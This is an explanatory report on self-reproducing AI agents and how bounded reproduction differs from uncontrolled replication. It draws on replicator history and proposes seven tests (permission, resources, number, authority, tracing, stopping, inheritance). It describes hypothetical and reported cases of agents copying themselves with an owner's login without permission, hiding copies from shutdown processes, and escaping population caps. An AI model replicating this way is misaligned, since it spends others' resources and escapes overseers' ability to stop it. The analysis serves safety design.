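# Safe self-reproduction in AI systems: bounded reproduction and uncontrolled replication

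## What it means for an AI agent to reproduce

An AI agent reproduces when it makes another working agent that can do what it does, including making more agents. An *AI agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can use tools and act over many steps. For example, it might open a file, run a command, look at the result, and then try something else.

AI agents now routinely start other agents. A programmer who asks a coding agent to check a large piece of software may, without noticing, start several helper agents that each read part of the code and report back. Yet the companies that build the most capable models treat an AI system copying itself without permission as one of the most serious risks. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) noted in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all put self-replication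 at the highest level of their risk guidelines.

A *child agent* is any agent that another agent creates and sets running, whether or not it is a copy. A *replica* is a child agent that can do what its parent does, including make children of its own. *Self-reproduction* is the making of working replicas, with or without permission. A *lineage* is an agent together with all its descendants. In *bounded reproduction*, limits on number, resources, authority and lifetime apply to every descendant, and a responsible person can stop them all. *Uncontrolled replication* happens without permission, uses resources nobody granted, or cannot be stopped.

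The same technical steps can lead to either bounded reproduction or uncontrolled replication. Distinguishing the two requires finding the conditions under which an agent's descendants stay limited in number, resources, authority and lifetime, however many generations there are.

### The parts of an agent

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. This definition is slightly incomplete for reproduction, because whether a copy will run also depends on the agent's files, its credentials and a computer.

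The *model weights* are the file of learned numbers that make up the model. They do nothing until a separate program, the model server, loads them into the memory of suitable chips and uses them to answer requests. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight". Others keep the weights private and sell access over the network. A customer's agent reaches this kind of *hosted* model with a key that identifies the account to bill.

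The *harness* is the program around the model. It sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, carries out what the reply requests and sends back the result. Barbaste and colleagues count seven parts in a harness: this loop, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the safety checks, a way to extend the harness, and orchestration, which starts other agents and coordinates them. Not every harness has all seven. Mini-SWE-agent, a research system of about 100 lines of code, does not start other agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an agent can start other agents, which can start more.

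A model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so whatever distinguishes two agents on the same model has to be in text that the harness gives the model again each time. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, keeps this text in a folder of ordinary files. Its documentation page *Agent workspace* lists files for operating rules, persona and tone, a name, a description of the user, a curated long-term memory and daily logs. The harness limits most of these files to 20,000 characters each in the prompt, and the total to about 60,000, unless the owner changes the settings.

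Credentials are the keys, passwords and logins the agent uses to reach anything outside its own folder, including the hosted model. OpenClaw stores them elsewhere on the disk, and its developers warn users not to put secrets in the folder with the instruction files. So a copy of that folder contains the agent's character and memory but not its credentials. An agent's *grant* is the set of permissions it holds, such as the files it may write or the sites it may reach, and credentials make up a good part of it.

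An agent also needs a computer to run on. The harness can run on almost any machine, but a hosted model runs in its provider's data centre. The typical agent therefore runs on two machines with different owners, either of whom can switch it off.

These parts differ enormously in size. About 50 kilobytes of text define one OpenClaw agent. The rest of the harness is public, and a new machine can download it. A model with 500 billion parameters (the learned numbers) takes up 1 terabyte at two bytes each, 20 million times as much as the text. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, uploading the text would take 0.04 seconds and uploading the model a little over nine days.

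Some models use fewer than two bytes per parameter. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, but its published files take up 1.56 terabytes, or just over half a byte per parameter (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The transfer can also be fast. At 10 gigabits a second, a speed closer to that between data centres, 1 terabyte takes under a quarter of an hour. Finding a machine to run the weights is harder. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists as compatible hardware a Dell server built around Nvidia's B300 chips, which an agent would not find idle on an ordinary office network.

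### What a child can be

"Copy" can therefore mean several things, depending on which parts the parent passes on.

| Kind of child | What the parent passes on | What the child still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent with a fresh context | A task, often with standing instructions and the same model | The parent's harness, computer and access to a model |
| Fork | The whole conversation so far, with the same instructions, tools and model | The same as for a fresh sub-agent |
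| Copy of the instruction files | A few text files, perhaps with credentials | A server, a harness to download, a hosted model and an account that pays for it |
| Copy of the weights | The model itself, with harness and files | Specialised chips, electricity and a place to run unhindered |
| Newly trained successor | Perhaps data, code or methods, but not necessarily any weights | A data centre for training, and afterwards whatever any model needs to run |

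A *sub-agent* is a child that an agent creates inside its own harness to do part of its task. According to Anthropic's documentation, an ordinary sub-agent in Claude Code starts with its own system prompt (the standing instructions that open the conversation), usually the project's instruction files, and a message from the parent describing the job. It cannot see the parent's conversation, and the parent receives only its final report. By default, sub-agents can start others down to three layers below the main conversation, and Claude Code allows at most 20 to run at once but does not limit the total over a session. Anthropic tells developers that the model decides when to start sub-agents and how many, so one prompt can grow into a tree of agents. The default settings in OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* are stricter. A sub-agent cannot start any of its own, and no agent can have more than five active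 children at a time.

A sub-agent can start with a fresh context and still have its parent's permissions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in several permission modes. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside its assigned folder if and only if its parent could. An owner can give a sub-agent fewer tools, but this does not happen automatically.

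A *fork* is the nearest thing to splitting a running agent in two. It starts with everything in the parent's context, which helps when briefing a new agent would take too long or when several approaches should be tried from the same starting point. A fork in Claude Code is not quite a replica of its parent because it cannot start another fork, though it can start ordinary sub-agents until it reaches the depth limit.

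*From Text to Life* (2024), a survey of how language models and the study of artificial life can contribute to each other, defines system-level self-replication as a system making a copy of itself or of its components. It treats agents that start "siblings" to divide up a task as an early form of this. Pan and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a replica has the same functions as the original, stays alive after the copying, is separate from the original, and is made without human help. Under the looser definition, nearly every modern coding agent reproduces routinely, so the term no longer singles out worrying behavior. The stricter definition leaves out large trees of sub-agents, which can spend money and change files while they run. This report therefore uses "child agent" for the wide class and "replica" for the narrow one.

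A child made by copying the instruction files runs outside the parent's harness, on its own machine, and can outlive its parent, but it has no model of its own and sends every prompt to a provider. Pan and colleagues chose not to test OpenAI's and Google's hosted models because the original and the copy would both stop if the provider shut down its server. The child can also have a different character from its parent. The Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, runs several OpenClaw agents, and its *OpenClaw AI Agents* introduces one named Flux, which was created through a conversation with another agent, Ash, rather than set up by a person. Flux is a child of Ash in the sense used here and has its own persona.

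An agent whose weights have been copied to another machine can run there without the model's provider. Pan and colleagues count such an agent as alive when both its model server and its main program are running, so a replica needs both. In some of their failed trials, agents driven by Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a copy that could not respond because no model was running behind it, or started a dummy server in the model's place. A complete copy still needs chips and power that belong to somebody, but no company can shut it down by closing an account.

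A successor model differs from the other cases because its parent may copy nothing of itself. An agent that trained a new model, put it in a harness and ran it would have produced a child by the definition above, and a replica if the child could do as much as its parent. Today, labs supply the data centres and decide to train. But Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* reported in 2026 that the leading labs are also pursuing systems that improve themselves without human direction. As agents do more of the work of producing new models, it becomes less far-fetched to call those models their offspring.

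### From a request to a second running agent

Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw agent tells it to set up a copy of itself on a rented server. The agent has the login for her account with DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers by the month.

The harness combines her message with the instruction files and a list of available tools, and sends them to the hosted model. The model's reply contains a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model for the next step, and everything that follows repeats this loop.

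First the agent orders a server. OpenClaw's *DigitalOcean*, a setup guide written for human users, suggests one with a single processor core, 1 gigabyte of memory and 25 gigabytes of disk, at about $6 a month. The agent then connects to the server, installs OpenClaw from the public download and copies over its own instruction and memory files.

The new machine now holds the parent's character, but the copy can't do anything yet. It needs access to a model to think and a connection to a messaging app to receive messages. OpenClaw's *Migration guide* warns that copying the settings file to a new machine is not enough, because the model keys and messaging logins are stored separately. Our agent can copy its own keys, or the owner can issue new ones. Separate keys let her later cut off one agent without affecting the other. The agent then starts the OpenClaw service on the server and checks that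 it is running. The guide estimates that installation takes a person about 20 minutes.

There are now two agents. They have the same character and the same memories up to that evening, and they begin to differ when one receives a message that the other doesn't. The small server has far too little memory to run a model, and Kimi K3's files are more than sixty times the size of its disk. Both agents therefore send their prompts to the same model at the provider, and the owner pays both bills.

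If the copy also has the tools and the DigitalOcean login, it is a replica, because it could repeat the whole process. The *reproduction number* is the average number of working replicas that one agent produces in its lifetime; so far the parent has made one and the copy none. The owner is still in control, since she asked for the copy, knows where it runs and can delete the server. But almost all the commands would be the same if she had not asked for it, or if she forgot about the server the next day, so tests for boundedness have to cover permission, resources and the power to stop the copy.

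### Copying a file, moving house and improving oneself

Making a replica takes more than copying files. OpenClaw's developers advise owners to back up the agent's instruction files to private online storage, but an agent that does this every night has not reproduced. The backups are only material for a copy, as are downloaded weights that no server has loaded. A backup can still matter for safety, because somebody may start an agent from it later, after the original is gone.

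Moving an agent is a different case. The migration guide instructs the user to stop the old installation before copying it, so that one agent is running before the move and one after. If the user skips that step or restarts the old machine afterwards, the same procedure produces two running agents.

Self-improvement changes an agent without creating another one. The Bau Lab's agents needed email, so they installed the software and recorded how they had done it. When a restart deleted components their browser depended on, they restored the components and wrote a script to prevent it from happening again. These changes made each agent more capable but created no new agents. An agent can also reproduce without improving, and the copy on the rented server is no more capable than its parent. An agent can do both at once by editing the instruction files before it starts the copy or by training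 a successor. The child then differs from its parent and can pass the difference on to any children it makes.

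## Self-reproducing machines, from von Neumann to replicators that need their makers

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Ordinary factories suggest not, since the cars an assembly line makes can't build another assembly line. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) also lists a logical objection. To copy itself, a machine would need a description of itself. Because that description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

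Von Neumann presented a four-part design for a self-reproducing machine in lectures in 1948 and 1949. Arthur Burks completed the work and published it in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

- The constructor, A, builds any machine whose description it receives, provided the right parts are at hand.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, operates A and B in the right order.
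- The description is a tape that specifies A, B and C and nothing else. Call it d(A+B+C).

Reproduction then takes three steps.

1. C gives the tape to A, which follows it as instructions and builds a new A, B and C. The new machine has no tape yet.
2. C gives the same tape to B, which copies it mark by mark.
3. C puts the copy into the new machine, switches it on and lets go.

The child, like the parent, consists of A+B+C together with d(A+B+C). The regress never starts because the tape doesn't have to describe itself. The parent copies the tape into the child, and copying something doesn't require a description of it.

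The double use of the tape also explains heredity. Suppose one mark on it changes. In step 1 the constructor builds a slightly different child, and in step 2 the copier passes on the altered tape, so the grandchildren differ too. A dent in the parent's body has no such effect, because the constructor works only from the tape. Most changes to the description of A, B or C would ruin the machine's ability to reproduce. Von Neumann therefore added a further part, D, which performs the machine's other functions, and put its description on the same tape. A change to D's description alters what the descendants do but leaves their reproduction intact, so a lineage can become more complicated over time.

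Von Neumann drew up his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA, but living cells turned out to work in much the same way. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins and separately copies the DNA for its daughter cell. An OpenClaw agent's instruction files also have two uses, since the model reads them as instructions and the copy command copies them as plain data. An edit to the files carries over to every later copy.

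### Smaller machines and richer surroundings

Von Neumann first pictured his machine floating in a "sea" of spare parts. It would pick up a part, test whether it was the one listed on the tape, throw it back if not, and try again. This model was easy to imagine but hard to prove anything about. At the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, he moved the problem onto an endless grid of cells, a *cellular automaton*. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its state at each time step depends on its own previous state and those of its four neighbours. The machine is a pattern on this grid. It builds by extending an arm into blank cells and switching them to the states listed on the tape.

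For decades, nobody saw a machine of this kind run. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation in 1995, using 32 states instead of 29. Its body took up 6,329 cells and its tape 145,315. Making one copy took 63 billion ticks, or about two years on a simulator running a thousand ticks a second.

Edgar Codd showed in 1968 that 8 states were enough. Christopher Langton simplified the design further in 1984 by dropping the requirement that the constructor be able to build anything. His machine is a loop of fewer than a hundred cells that can build only another loop. Its instructions circulate around the loop, steer the growing arm and pass into the offspring, so they are still used in both of the ways von Neumann described. This simplicity leaves small loops with few working variants and little room to evolve.

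A self-reproducing machine can be simplified further if its surroundings supply more of the parts ready-made. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a row of industrial robots, each complete except for one missing fuse. A working robot picks up a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which then works too. In a sense the first robot has reproduced, but nearly all the complexity was there already. Their example at the other extreme is a machine that could assemble a copy of itself from a hot gas of loose atoms. They suggest measuring the difficulty of replication by the length of the shortest program that can carry it out. That length is about a million bits for von Neumann's grid machine and up to a trillion for a factory that starts from lunar soil.

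An agent that copies its instruction files to a rented server is close to the robot with the fuse. It supplies about 400,000 bits of text, while the server, operating system, harness and model are already in place.

### A factory on the Moon

The most detailed plan for a physical replicator came from NASA. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of replicators proposed or built by then, traces the plan to a 1979 workshop. The participants wanted to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with a delivery of 100 tons of machinery. An ordinary factory of that size would take 6,000 years to make them, while one that first built more factories would take less than 20.

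A summer study at the University of Santa Clara worked out the idea of a self-reproducing factory in 1980. Its 100-ton "seed" would produce 100 tons a year, enough for one copy of itself. If every factory builds its own copy, the number doubles each year. Freitas and Gilbreath calculate that this gives 512 factories after ten years, with the first year spent on setup. If all the factories work together on each new one, the hundredth takes only a hundredth of a year to build. The number of factories then grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 2, and after ten years there are more than 12,000, with a combined output of over a million tons a year.

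The study uses *closure* to mean such a factory's ability to make everything it consists of, and splits it into matter, energy and information. Making a part takes machines, which may contain new kinds of part, which take further machines. The list of parts is finite if each part adds fewer than one new part on average, and otherwise never ends. At an average of one half, a design that starts with 1,000 parts ends with 2,000.

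Full closure was theoretically possible but required processing a lot of lunar soil. A factory made of only 18 chemical elements would have to process 45 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of product, and one made of the 84 elements that American industry uses would have to process 2,984 kilograms. All the designs reached 90 percent closure at between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. The study concluded that it might well be cheaper to ship the last 5 or 10 percent from Earth. These "vitamin parts" would be light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The replicator that needs its makers thus first appears here as a way to save money. It also gives whoever ships the electronics some control over how many factories are built.

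The study considered two ways to stop the factories deliberately. The first was to have their instructions count each generation and end the process at a preset one. Alex Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University, has since proposed biologically inspired controls that cap the number of replication cycles, according to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*. The study's second method was a radio signal from Earth that would cut the main power line. Freitas and Gilbreath thought this would be comparatively easy, because a factory draws its power from a central plant, whereas an organism generates energy in every cell.

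Von Neumann's scheme shows why the power line is the sturdier of these controls. Each copy inherits a cutoff written on the tape, but it also inherits any change that deletes the cutoff, and such a change can't remove a power switch that isn't on the tape. *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982), a follow-up by a member of the NASA team, also puts most of the restraint outside the single factory. One central system powers a whole field of factories, and a level of management above them stops the field's growth at the planned capacity and reprograms any factory that has picked up copying errors.

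The team still doubted that anyone could keep control of a large population of much smaller replicators. They also asked what a machine would need in order to find and disable its own off switch. They concluded that it would have to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs, and rebuild or reconfigure itself. A machine that lacked any one of these abilities probably could not do it. That was reassuring in 1980, but present-day coding agents write programs routinely, and an agent whose harness is in files it is allowed to read and edit can inspect and reconfigure a good part of itself.

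NASA never funded the project.

### Gray goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler moved the replicator from the scale of factories to that of molecules. He imagined an *assembler*, a device that builds things atom by atom, including more assemblers. If one assembler in a bottle of chemicals copied itself every 1,000 seconds, and its copies did the same, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching 68 billion. Drexler wrote that they would outweigh the Earth in under two days if the chemicals didn't run out, but that they would run out long before then.

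The bottle eventually runs dry, so the example shows the limits of replication as well as its growth. The danger would come from a replicator that could feed on whatever it found outdoors. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", an outcome he called "gray goo". The term takes up only two paragraphs and a note in his book, but a popular magazine picked it up the same year and it became the best-known idea in the field. In 2004 Drexler said he wished he had never used it, because the fear had hindered research on nanotechnology that involves no self-replication.

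### Designs that keep a replicator dependent

One response to gray goo was to design replicators that depend on their makers. Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if its design prevents it from surviving mutation or evolving, and if it doesn't compete with living things for resources. They think the law should prohibit all others. Their two main methods for making a replicator safe are to withhold the instructions it needs to copy itself and to withhold some of the materials.

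A design that withholds the instructions from the replicator is called a *broadcast architecture*. Von Neumann's machine, the lunar factory and Drexler's first assembler all carry a complete plan of themselves. In a broadcast design, a central computer holds the plan and sends simple instructions, one at a time, to a great many constructors, which carry out each one as it arrives. The constructors store no plan and have almost no machinery for interpreting one. Freitas and Merkle see three advantages: the part that has to replicate is smaller and simpler, its operators can quickly switch it to making something else, and it can do nothing on its own.

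Freitas and Merkle's biological example is the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Ribosomes hold no genes and can make proteins only from messenger molecules that the nucleus sends out. In one experiment they cite, researchers cut the production of a particular protein by 98 percent by blocking its messenger.

A constructor that waits for each instruction to be broadcast stops if the signal is lost for any reason, whereas a remote off switch works only if its signal gets through. Freitas and Merkle find the same principle in the rules of *BattleBots*, a televised contest between armed robots, which require a robot's drive and weapons to shut down within one second of losing the radio link. Because somebody else may learn to transmit instructions, the Foresight Guidelines, a set of safety rules for nanotechnology that Freitas, Merkle and others drafted in 1999 and 2000, recommend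 encrypting them.

The *vitamin architecture* limits a replicator by withholding materials, because the replicator needs some part that it cannot make. The NASA team used this approach as an economy measure, but it can also serve as a safety device. In a scheme called exponential assembly, tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling in number until they cover both surfaces. Freitas and Merkle point out that the arms need parts made by lithography (the process that makes computer chips), power from outside and control signals from a computer. Although the arms multiply exponentially, an arm cut off from these supplies could do nothing.

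A stricter version makes the replicator depend on an artificial fuel or ingredient that does not occur in nature. Because only its makers have this material, the replicator cannot gather it from its surroundings, and the amount they supply limits how many copies there can be. An ordinary vitamin part, by contrast, might be available elsewhere, or the machine might eventually learn to make a substitute.

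The Guidelines also recommend that if a device does carry its own blueprint, its designers encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it. A changed mark then produces a child that doesn't work, rather than the slightly different working child it can produce in von Neumann's machine, so selection among copies has no working variants to act on.

### A factory instead of a creature

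Chris Phoenix and Drexler went further in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), arguing that useful manufacturing needs no free-living replicators. Besides building things, such a replicator would have to move around, gather energy, and find and process raw materials in the wild. Most of these abilities are of no use to a manufacturer. A desktop factory with specialised machines fixed in place and linked by conveyors makes the same goods more efficiently from purified supplies. It can also make the parts of another factory, so capacity can still grow exponentially, but nothing in it can move about, live off natural resources or mutate by small steps. Phoenix and Treder had already recommended a factory of this type in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), relatively large, self-contained and under central control.

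This is a good argument that gray goo won't arise by accident, because an engineer who sets out to build an efficient factory won't produce a self-sufficient predator by mistake. It is much less reassuring about someone who wants to build the predator. Phoenix and Drexler accept that a person could do so on purpose, and they want a ban. They reply that it would be very difficult, that few people would have a reason to try, and that ordinary weapons made with the same technology would be easier to build and a greater worry. Freitas and Merkle add that our defences against harmful organisms would have mechanical equivalents. These replies rest on guesses about difficulty and motive. They don't show that an inherently safe design would help, since someone who wants a dangerous replicator won't use one.

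Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* raises a different objection, that the ability to self-replicate is a poor criterion for judging the danger of either a runaway or a hijacking. A desktop factory, for example, can make another factory but is fairly harmless because somebody has to keep it supplied.

### Which dependences software can have

An agent on a hosted model already works much like a broadcast architecture. The agent cannot read the model's weights, its harness carries out one reply at a time, and the provider can stop every copy on an account without finding the machines they run on.

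The resemblance is weakest at the central computer. In Freitas and Merkle's design, people control that computer and the constructors are simple. With a hosted model, the server also produces the decisions. A provider answers far more requests than its staff could read, so its own data centre can send out instructions for making an unwanted copy without the staff knowing. The provider can still cut the agent off once someone notices.

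Changing the source of instructions is also easier in software. A molecular constructor could accept only one encrypted signal, whereas many harnesses can use models from several companies. If one provider cuts off an agent, its owner can connect it to another, and so can the agent if it is allowed to edit its own settings. The agent could also use an open-weight model if it has a machine able to run it. The strict form of the vitamin architecture requires an ingredient that the surroundings don't contain. Kimi K3 doesn't meet that requirement, because it is already available and Moonshot AI cannot take back downloaded copies.

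Keeping a model's weights secret does not completely prevent reproduction. The computer scientist Richard Laing, a member of the NASA team, showed in the 1970s that a machine can reproduce without having a description of itself, by sending out a small analyser that examines the machine piece by piece. An agent that cannot read its weights cannot examine itself this way, but it can collect a model's answers and train another model on them. This produces a newly trained successor that approximates the original model but is not a copy of it.

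A lunar factory without electronics is stuck, because there are none on the Moon. An agent can't make chips either, but it is surrounded by computers that other people have built, and early computer worms spread through such machines. For software, the scarce part is permission to use a chip, usually a key or a password. These make poor vitamins because they are short pieces of text that can be copied. Ten processors shipped to the Moon allow at most ten more robots with one processor each, but a parent agent can give the same key to a thousand children and still have it. The money or computing time behind the key does run out, provided that the issuer keeps the count on its own computers.

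Encrypting the blueprint helps less in an AI agent than in a molecular machine, because computers already copy files almost without error. The changes that matter in an agent's files come from editing. A digital signature can reveal an edit, but it limits reproduction only if the computer that would run the copy checks the signature and does not run an altered copy.

The analogy fails most clearly in the time and material each copy requires. A lunar factory has to dig up, refine and shape 100 tons of material for each copy, which takes a year. Going from one factory to 1,024 by doubling takes 11 years, and the engineers on Earth can change their minds at any point in that time. If each OpenClaw agent set up one copy in the 20 minutes a person needs, and had an account that would pay for it, the same ten doublings would take three hours and 20 minutes.

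Easy copying also undermines Phoenix and Drexler's reply that deliberate misuse would be "very difficult, with little to gain". Sub-agents inside a harness are the software equivalent of the desktop factory, since they do useful work and none of them needs to be able to survive outside. But the attempt now needs a laptop and a downloaded model instead of a new branch of engineering, which makes the reply a much weaker defence.

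Each running copy of a large model still occupies expensive chips and draws power. Access to the computers that run the model is therefore the nearest equivalent of the lunar factory's main power line, and limiting that access still works after the files have spread.

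## How bounded reproduction differs from uncontrolled replication

Wanted copies of a model differ from unwanted ones in who allowed the copy, who pays for it, what it may do and who can switch it off. Watching what an agent does is not enough to tell them apart, because the commands it runs can be almost the same in both cases. Cutting off the computers that run the model stops every copy, including the wanted ones.

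### Seven tests

Reproduction is bounded if every child in the lineage passes all of these tests.

1. Permission: somebody entitled to decide has allowed the parent to make this child.
2. Resources: the child runs only on machines, accounts and money that their owners have granted for this use, up to a stated amount and until a stated date.
3. Number: a ceiling set in advance limits how many descendants the lineage can ever have.
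4. Authority: the child's grant contains nothing that its parent's grant lacks.
5. Tracing: an investigator can identify the child and follow its ancestry back to a person or company that answers for it.
6. Stopping: that person or company can stop the child and all its descendants, whether or not the agents cooperate.
7. Inheritance: the other six tests also hold for the child's own children, for their children, and so on.

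The end date in the resources test limits lifetime. If nobody renews a child's server, the child stops without anyone having to find it.

Replication is uncontrolled if it fails the bound on permission, resources or stopping. A lineage that fails only the bound on number is unbounded, but somebody still controls it and can add a limit. Several everyday systems are like this.

An agent can have access without permission, since a working login shows only that a computer will accept its request, not that the login's owner wants it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a legal register for AI agents and compare this problem with an old common-law rule. Under that rule, a human agent may not hand on delegated authority without the consent of the person who gave it, because that person chose whose judgment to rely on. The rule doesn't govern AI agents, which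 are not agents in law. But Blycha and colleagues argue that its reasoning may apply to them even more strongly, since software can create helpers faster than anyone can review them. On this view, permission to do a task doesn't include permission to create child agents to do it.

In the proposed register, the organisation that deploys an agent decides beforehand whether it may replicate, for what purpose, how many times and for how many generations, so nobody has to approve each new agent separately. A parent agent cannot approve its own children's requests for exceptions, because that would return the decision to the group that needs checking.

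The number test needs a limit on the total number of agents ever started. A limit on how many run at once lets a lineage replace agents that stop forever, and approving each new agent individually can also fail. In the simulations in *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a population could escape even when an approver refused most requests, but a cap of 4,096 on the total held in every trial.

Tracing an agent has to lead to somebody who can act. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that keep trading and replicating after their owners have died or lost the keys. Even if the records for such an agent are in perfect order, the owner they identify may be dead or unable to control it.

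The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported a warning from Anthropic in October 2026 that models might spread through poorly secured household devices. They would be hard to shut down because there would be no central switch-off point. Such a lineage would fail the stopping test even if it had only a few members.

### Why the inheritance test carries the weight

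A reproduction limit that applies only to the original agent does not limit the total number of agents, because that agent's children can still make more. Suppose an owner lets an agent make three children, and she approves, pays for and records each one and keeps an off switch for it. The rule "no more than three" is in the parent's settings, but nobody copied it into the children's, and one of the children makes 50 more agents. An inspector who examines the parent finds nothing wrong, because the parent obeyed the rule.

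Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, mathematically analyzes populations of reproducing agents and finds several ways a population can break a collective limit even though each agent passes its own checks. In one of them, a child inherits a modified rule that permits descendants the original rule would have forbidden. Bodies have the same weakness, because their cells inherit controls on when to divide and those controls can fail, as they do in cancer.

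If every child's permissions fall within its parent's, then every descendant's permissions fall within the founder's. But limiting how many children each agent may have does not cap the total population. A rule of "at most two children each", passed on without error, still allows a total of 2,047 agents by the tenth generation. To cap the total, each child must receive a smaller allowance for reproduction than its parent had, or a single count kept outside the lineage must cover all its members. The generation counter in the plans for the lunar factory was a shrinking allowance of this kind.

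The second generation also matters for measuring what agents can do. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a test called Recursive Replication, in which an agent must deploy a copy of itself on another machine and the copy must then be able to do the same. If the copy can't, that line of replication ends, and the limits the copy inherits matter much less.

### Copying ability and likeness don't mark the difference

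An agent with any level of ability to copy itself could belong to a bounded lineage or an uncontrolled one. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades this ability on a scale that runs from an agent duplicating its own code in its working folder to spreading across networks. A second scale, for persistence, ends with copies that survive in the hardware. No level on either scale depends on whether anybody allowed the copy, which is reasonable in a measure of ability.

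Exact likeness is no better at distinguishing bounded reproduction from uncontrolled replication. An exact copy made on request, on a server with an end date, can be harmless, while a child that differs from its parent by one line may be dangerous if that line held the limit. Exact copying can even break a limit by itself. If an agent with five births left copies itself exactly, the child also has five births left, and so does every exact copy after that. Unless somebody outside keeps the count, a child in a bounded lineage must therefore have a smaller allowance than its parent.

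### Two objections

Some people will find these distinctions too fine and consider any agent that can reproduce unsafe. They have a point, since all seven tests rely on controls that can fail. Cadotte adds that an expanding permitted population can keep producing unpermitted copies, so their number can grow without limit even if monitors remove them so fast that each leaves fewer than one successor on average.

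The ability to reproduce consists of ordinary skills: copying files, renting a server and starting a program. A coding agent without them would be of little use, so banning the ability would come close to banning coding agents. The case for treating the ability itself as the danger is strongest where anyone can download the weights. Blycha and colleagues concede that their scheme does not prevent somebody from replicating an open-weight model on hardware outside the registered system. For such models, the ability and one willing person may be enough for uncontrolled replication. That is a good reason to keep permitted lineages small and to test capable agents more strictly, but the ability does not distinguish bounded reproduction from uncontrolled replication, since both require it.

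Programmers are more likely to object that starting a sub-agent is only a function call. The parent sends a request and waits for the result, and then the sub-agent is gone. This is true of many sub-agents. A sub-agent that cannot start others is a child but not a replica, so making it isn't self-reproduction. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish reproduction from "mere scaling". In their account, reproduction produces an independently running agent that can itself earn, adapt and reproduce.

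Starting a sub-agent is no longer like calling a function when the sub-agent can choose its own actions, spend money and start more sub-agents. The comparison is also less reassuring than it seems, because a function can call itself with no stopping condition. That familiar bug ends when the computer runs out of memory, but a tree of agents on a paid account may stop only when the account runs out of money.

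### Hard cases

Under Claude Code's default settings, a tree of sub-agents meets the permission criterion, because its user chose a tool that starts helpers, and the stopping criterion, because the sub-agents run inside one harness and end with it. It also meets the authority criterion, according to *Ring-0 by Default*, which found that sub-agents never had write access that their parents lacked. It fails the number criterion because the total has no default limit, but the user can fix this by adding one or setting a firm spending limit. If a sub-agent used the command line to start a program that kept running after the harness closed, ending the session would no longer stop everything the tree had produced.

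Suppose the OpenClaw owner with a DigitalOcean account doesn't ask for a copy, but the agent uses her login to make one overnight. The login works and she gets the bill, but she didn't authorize the agent to use her login or her money for this. The copy fails the permission and resource conditions, so this is uncontrolled replication, even if she deletes the server the next morning. Uncontrolled replication can do almost no harm, as with this one unwanted server at $6 a month.

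If she had asked for the copy before going to sleep, it would pass both tests but still wouldn't be bounded, because it too has her login and could rent a third server. She could fix this by giving the copy a model key but no login for renting servers.

A service agent that adds instances of itself when traffic rises can meet a definition of self-replication and still be reproducing within bounds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on dangerous capabilities, defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, including its weights, "without human supervision". A service agent that did this to handle traffic would meet the definition, and load balancing is one of the report's test scenarios. But the company may have approved the copying in advance, set a quota and a limit on the total number of copies created, and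 had its own servers count the instances and close idle ones. The agent would then pass every test for bounded reproduction, even if nobody supervised the copying as it happened.

An agent that reproduces within bounds can begin uncontrolled replication without learning any new skill. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* warns of agents that disregard quotas or instructions not to proliferate, and treats agents that hide their copying or spread without permission as more worrying. In one of its test scenarios, an automated process regularly shuts down some services to reclaim resources. An agent that puts a copy on machines nobody assigned to it, where this process can't reach, has broken the limits on permission and resources, and perhaps the requirement that copies can be stopped.

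### The seedbox network

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a network of seedboxes, which are servers that share files over BitTorrent. The network has no human operator after its first server. Each server offers freely licensed videos, holds a Bitcoin wallet and pays its own rent on a marketplace that accepts bitcoin. The servers aren't AI agents. They make all their decisions by a few fixed rules, without a language model, so the network is a good case for seeing what money alone can control.

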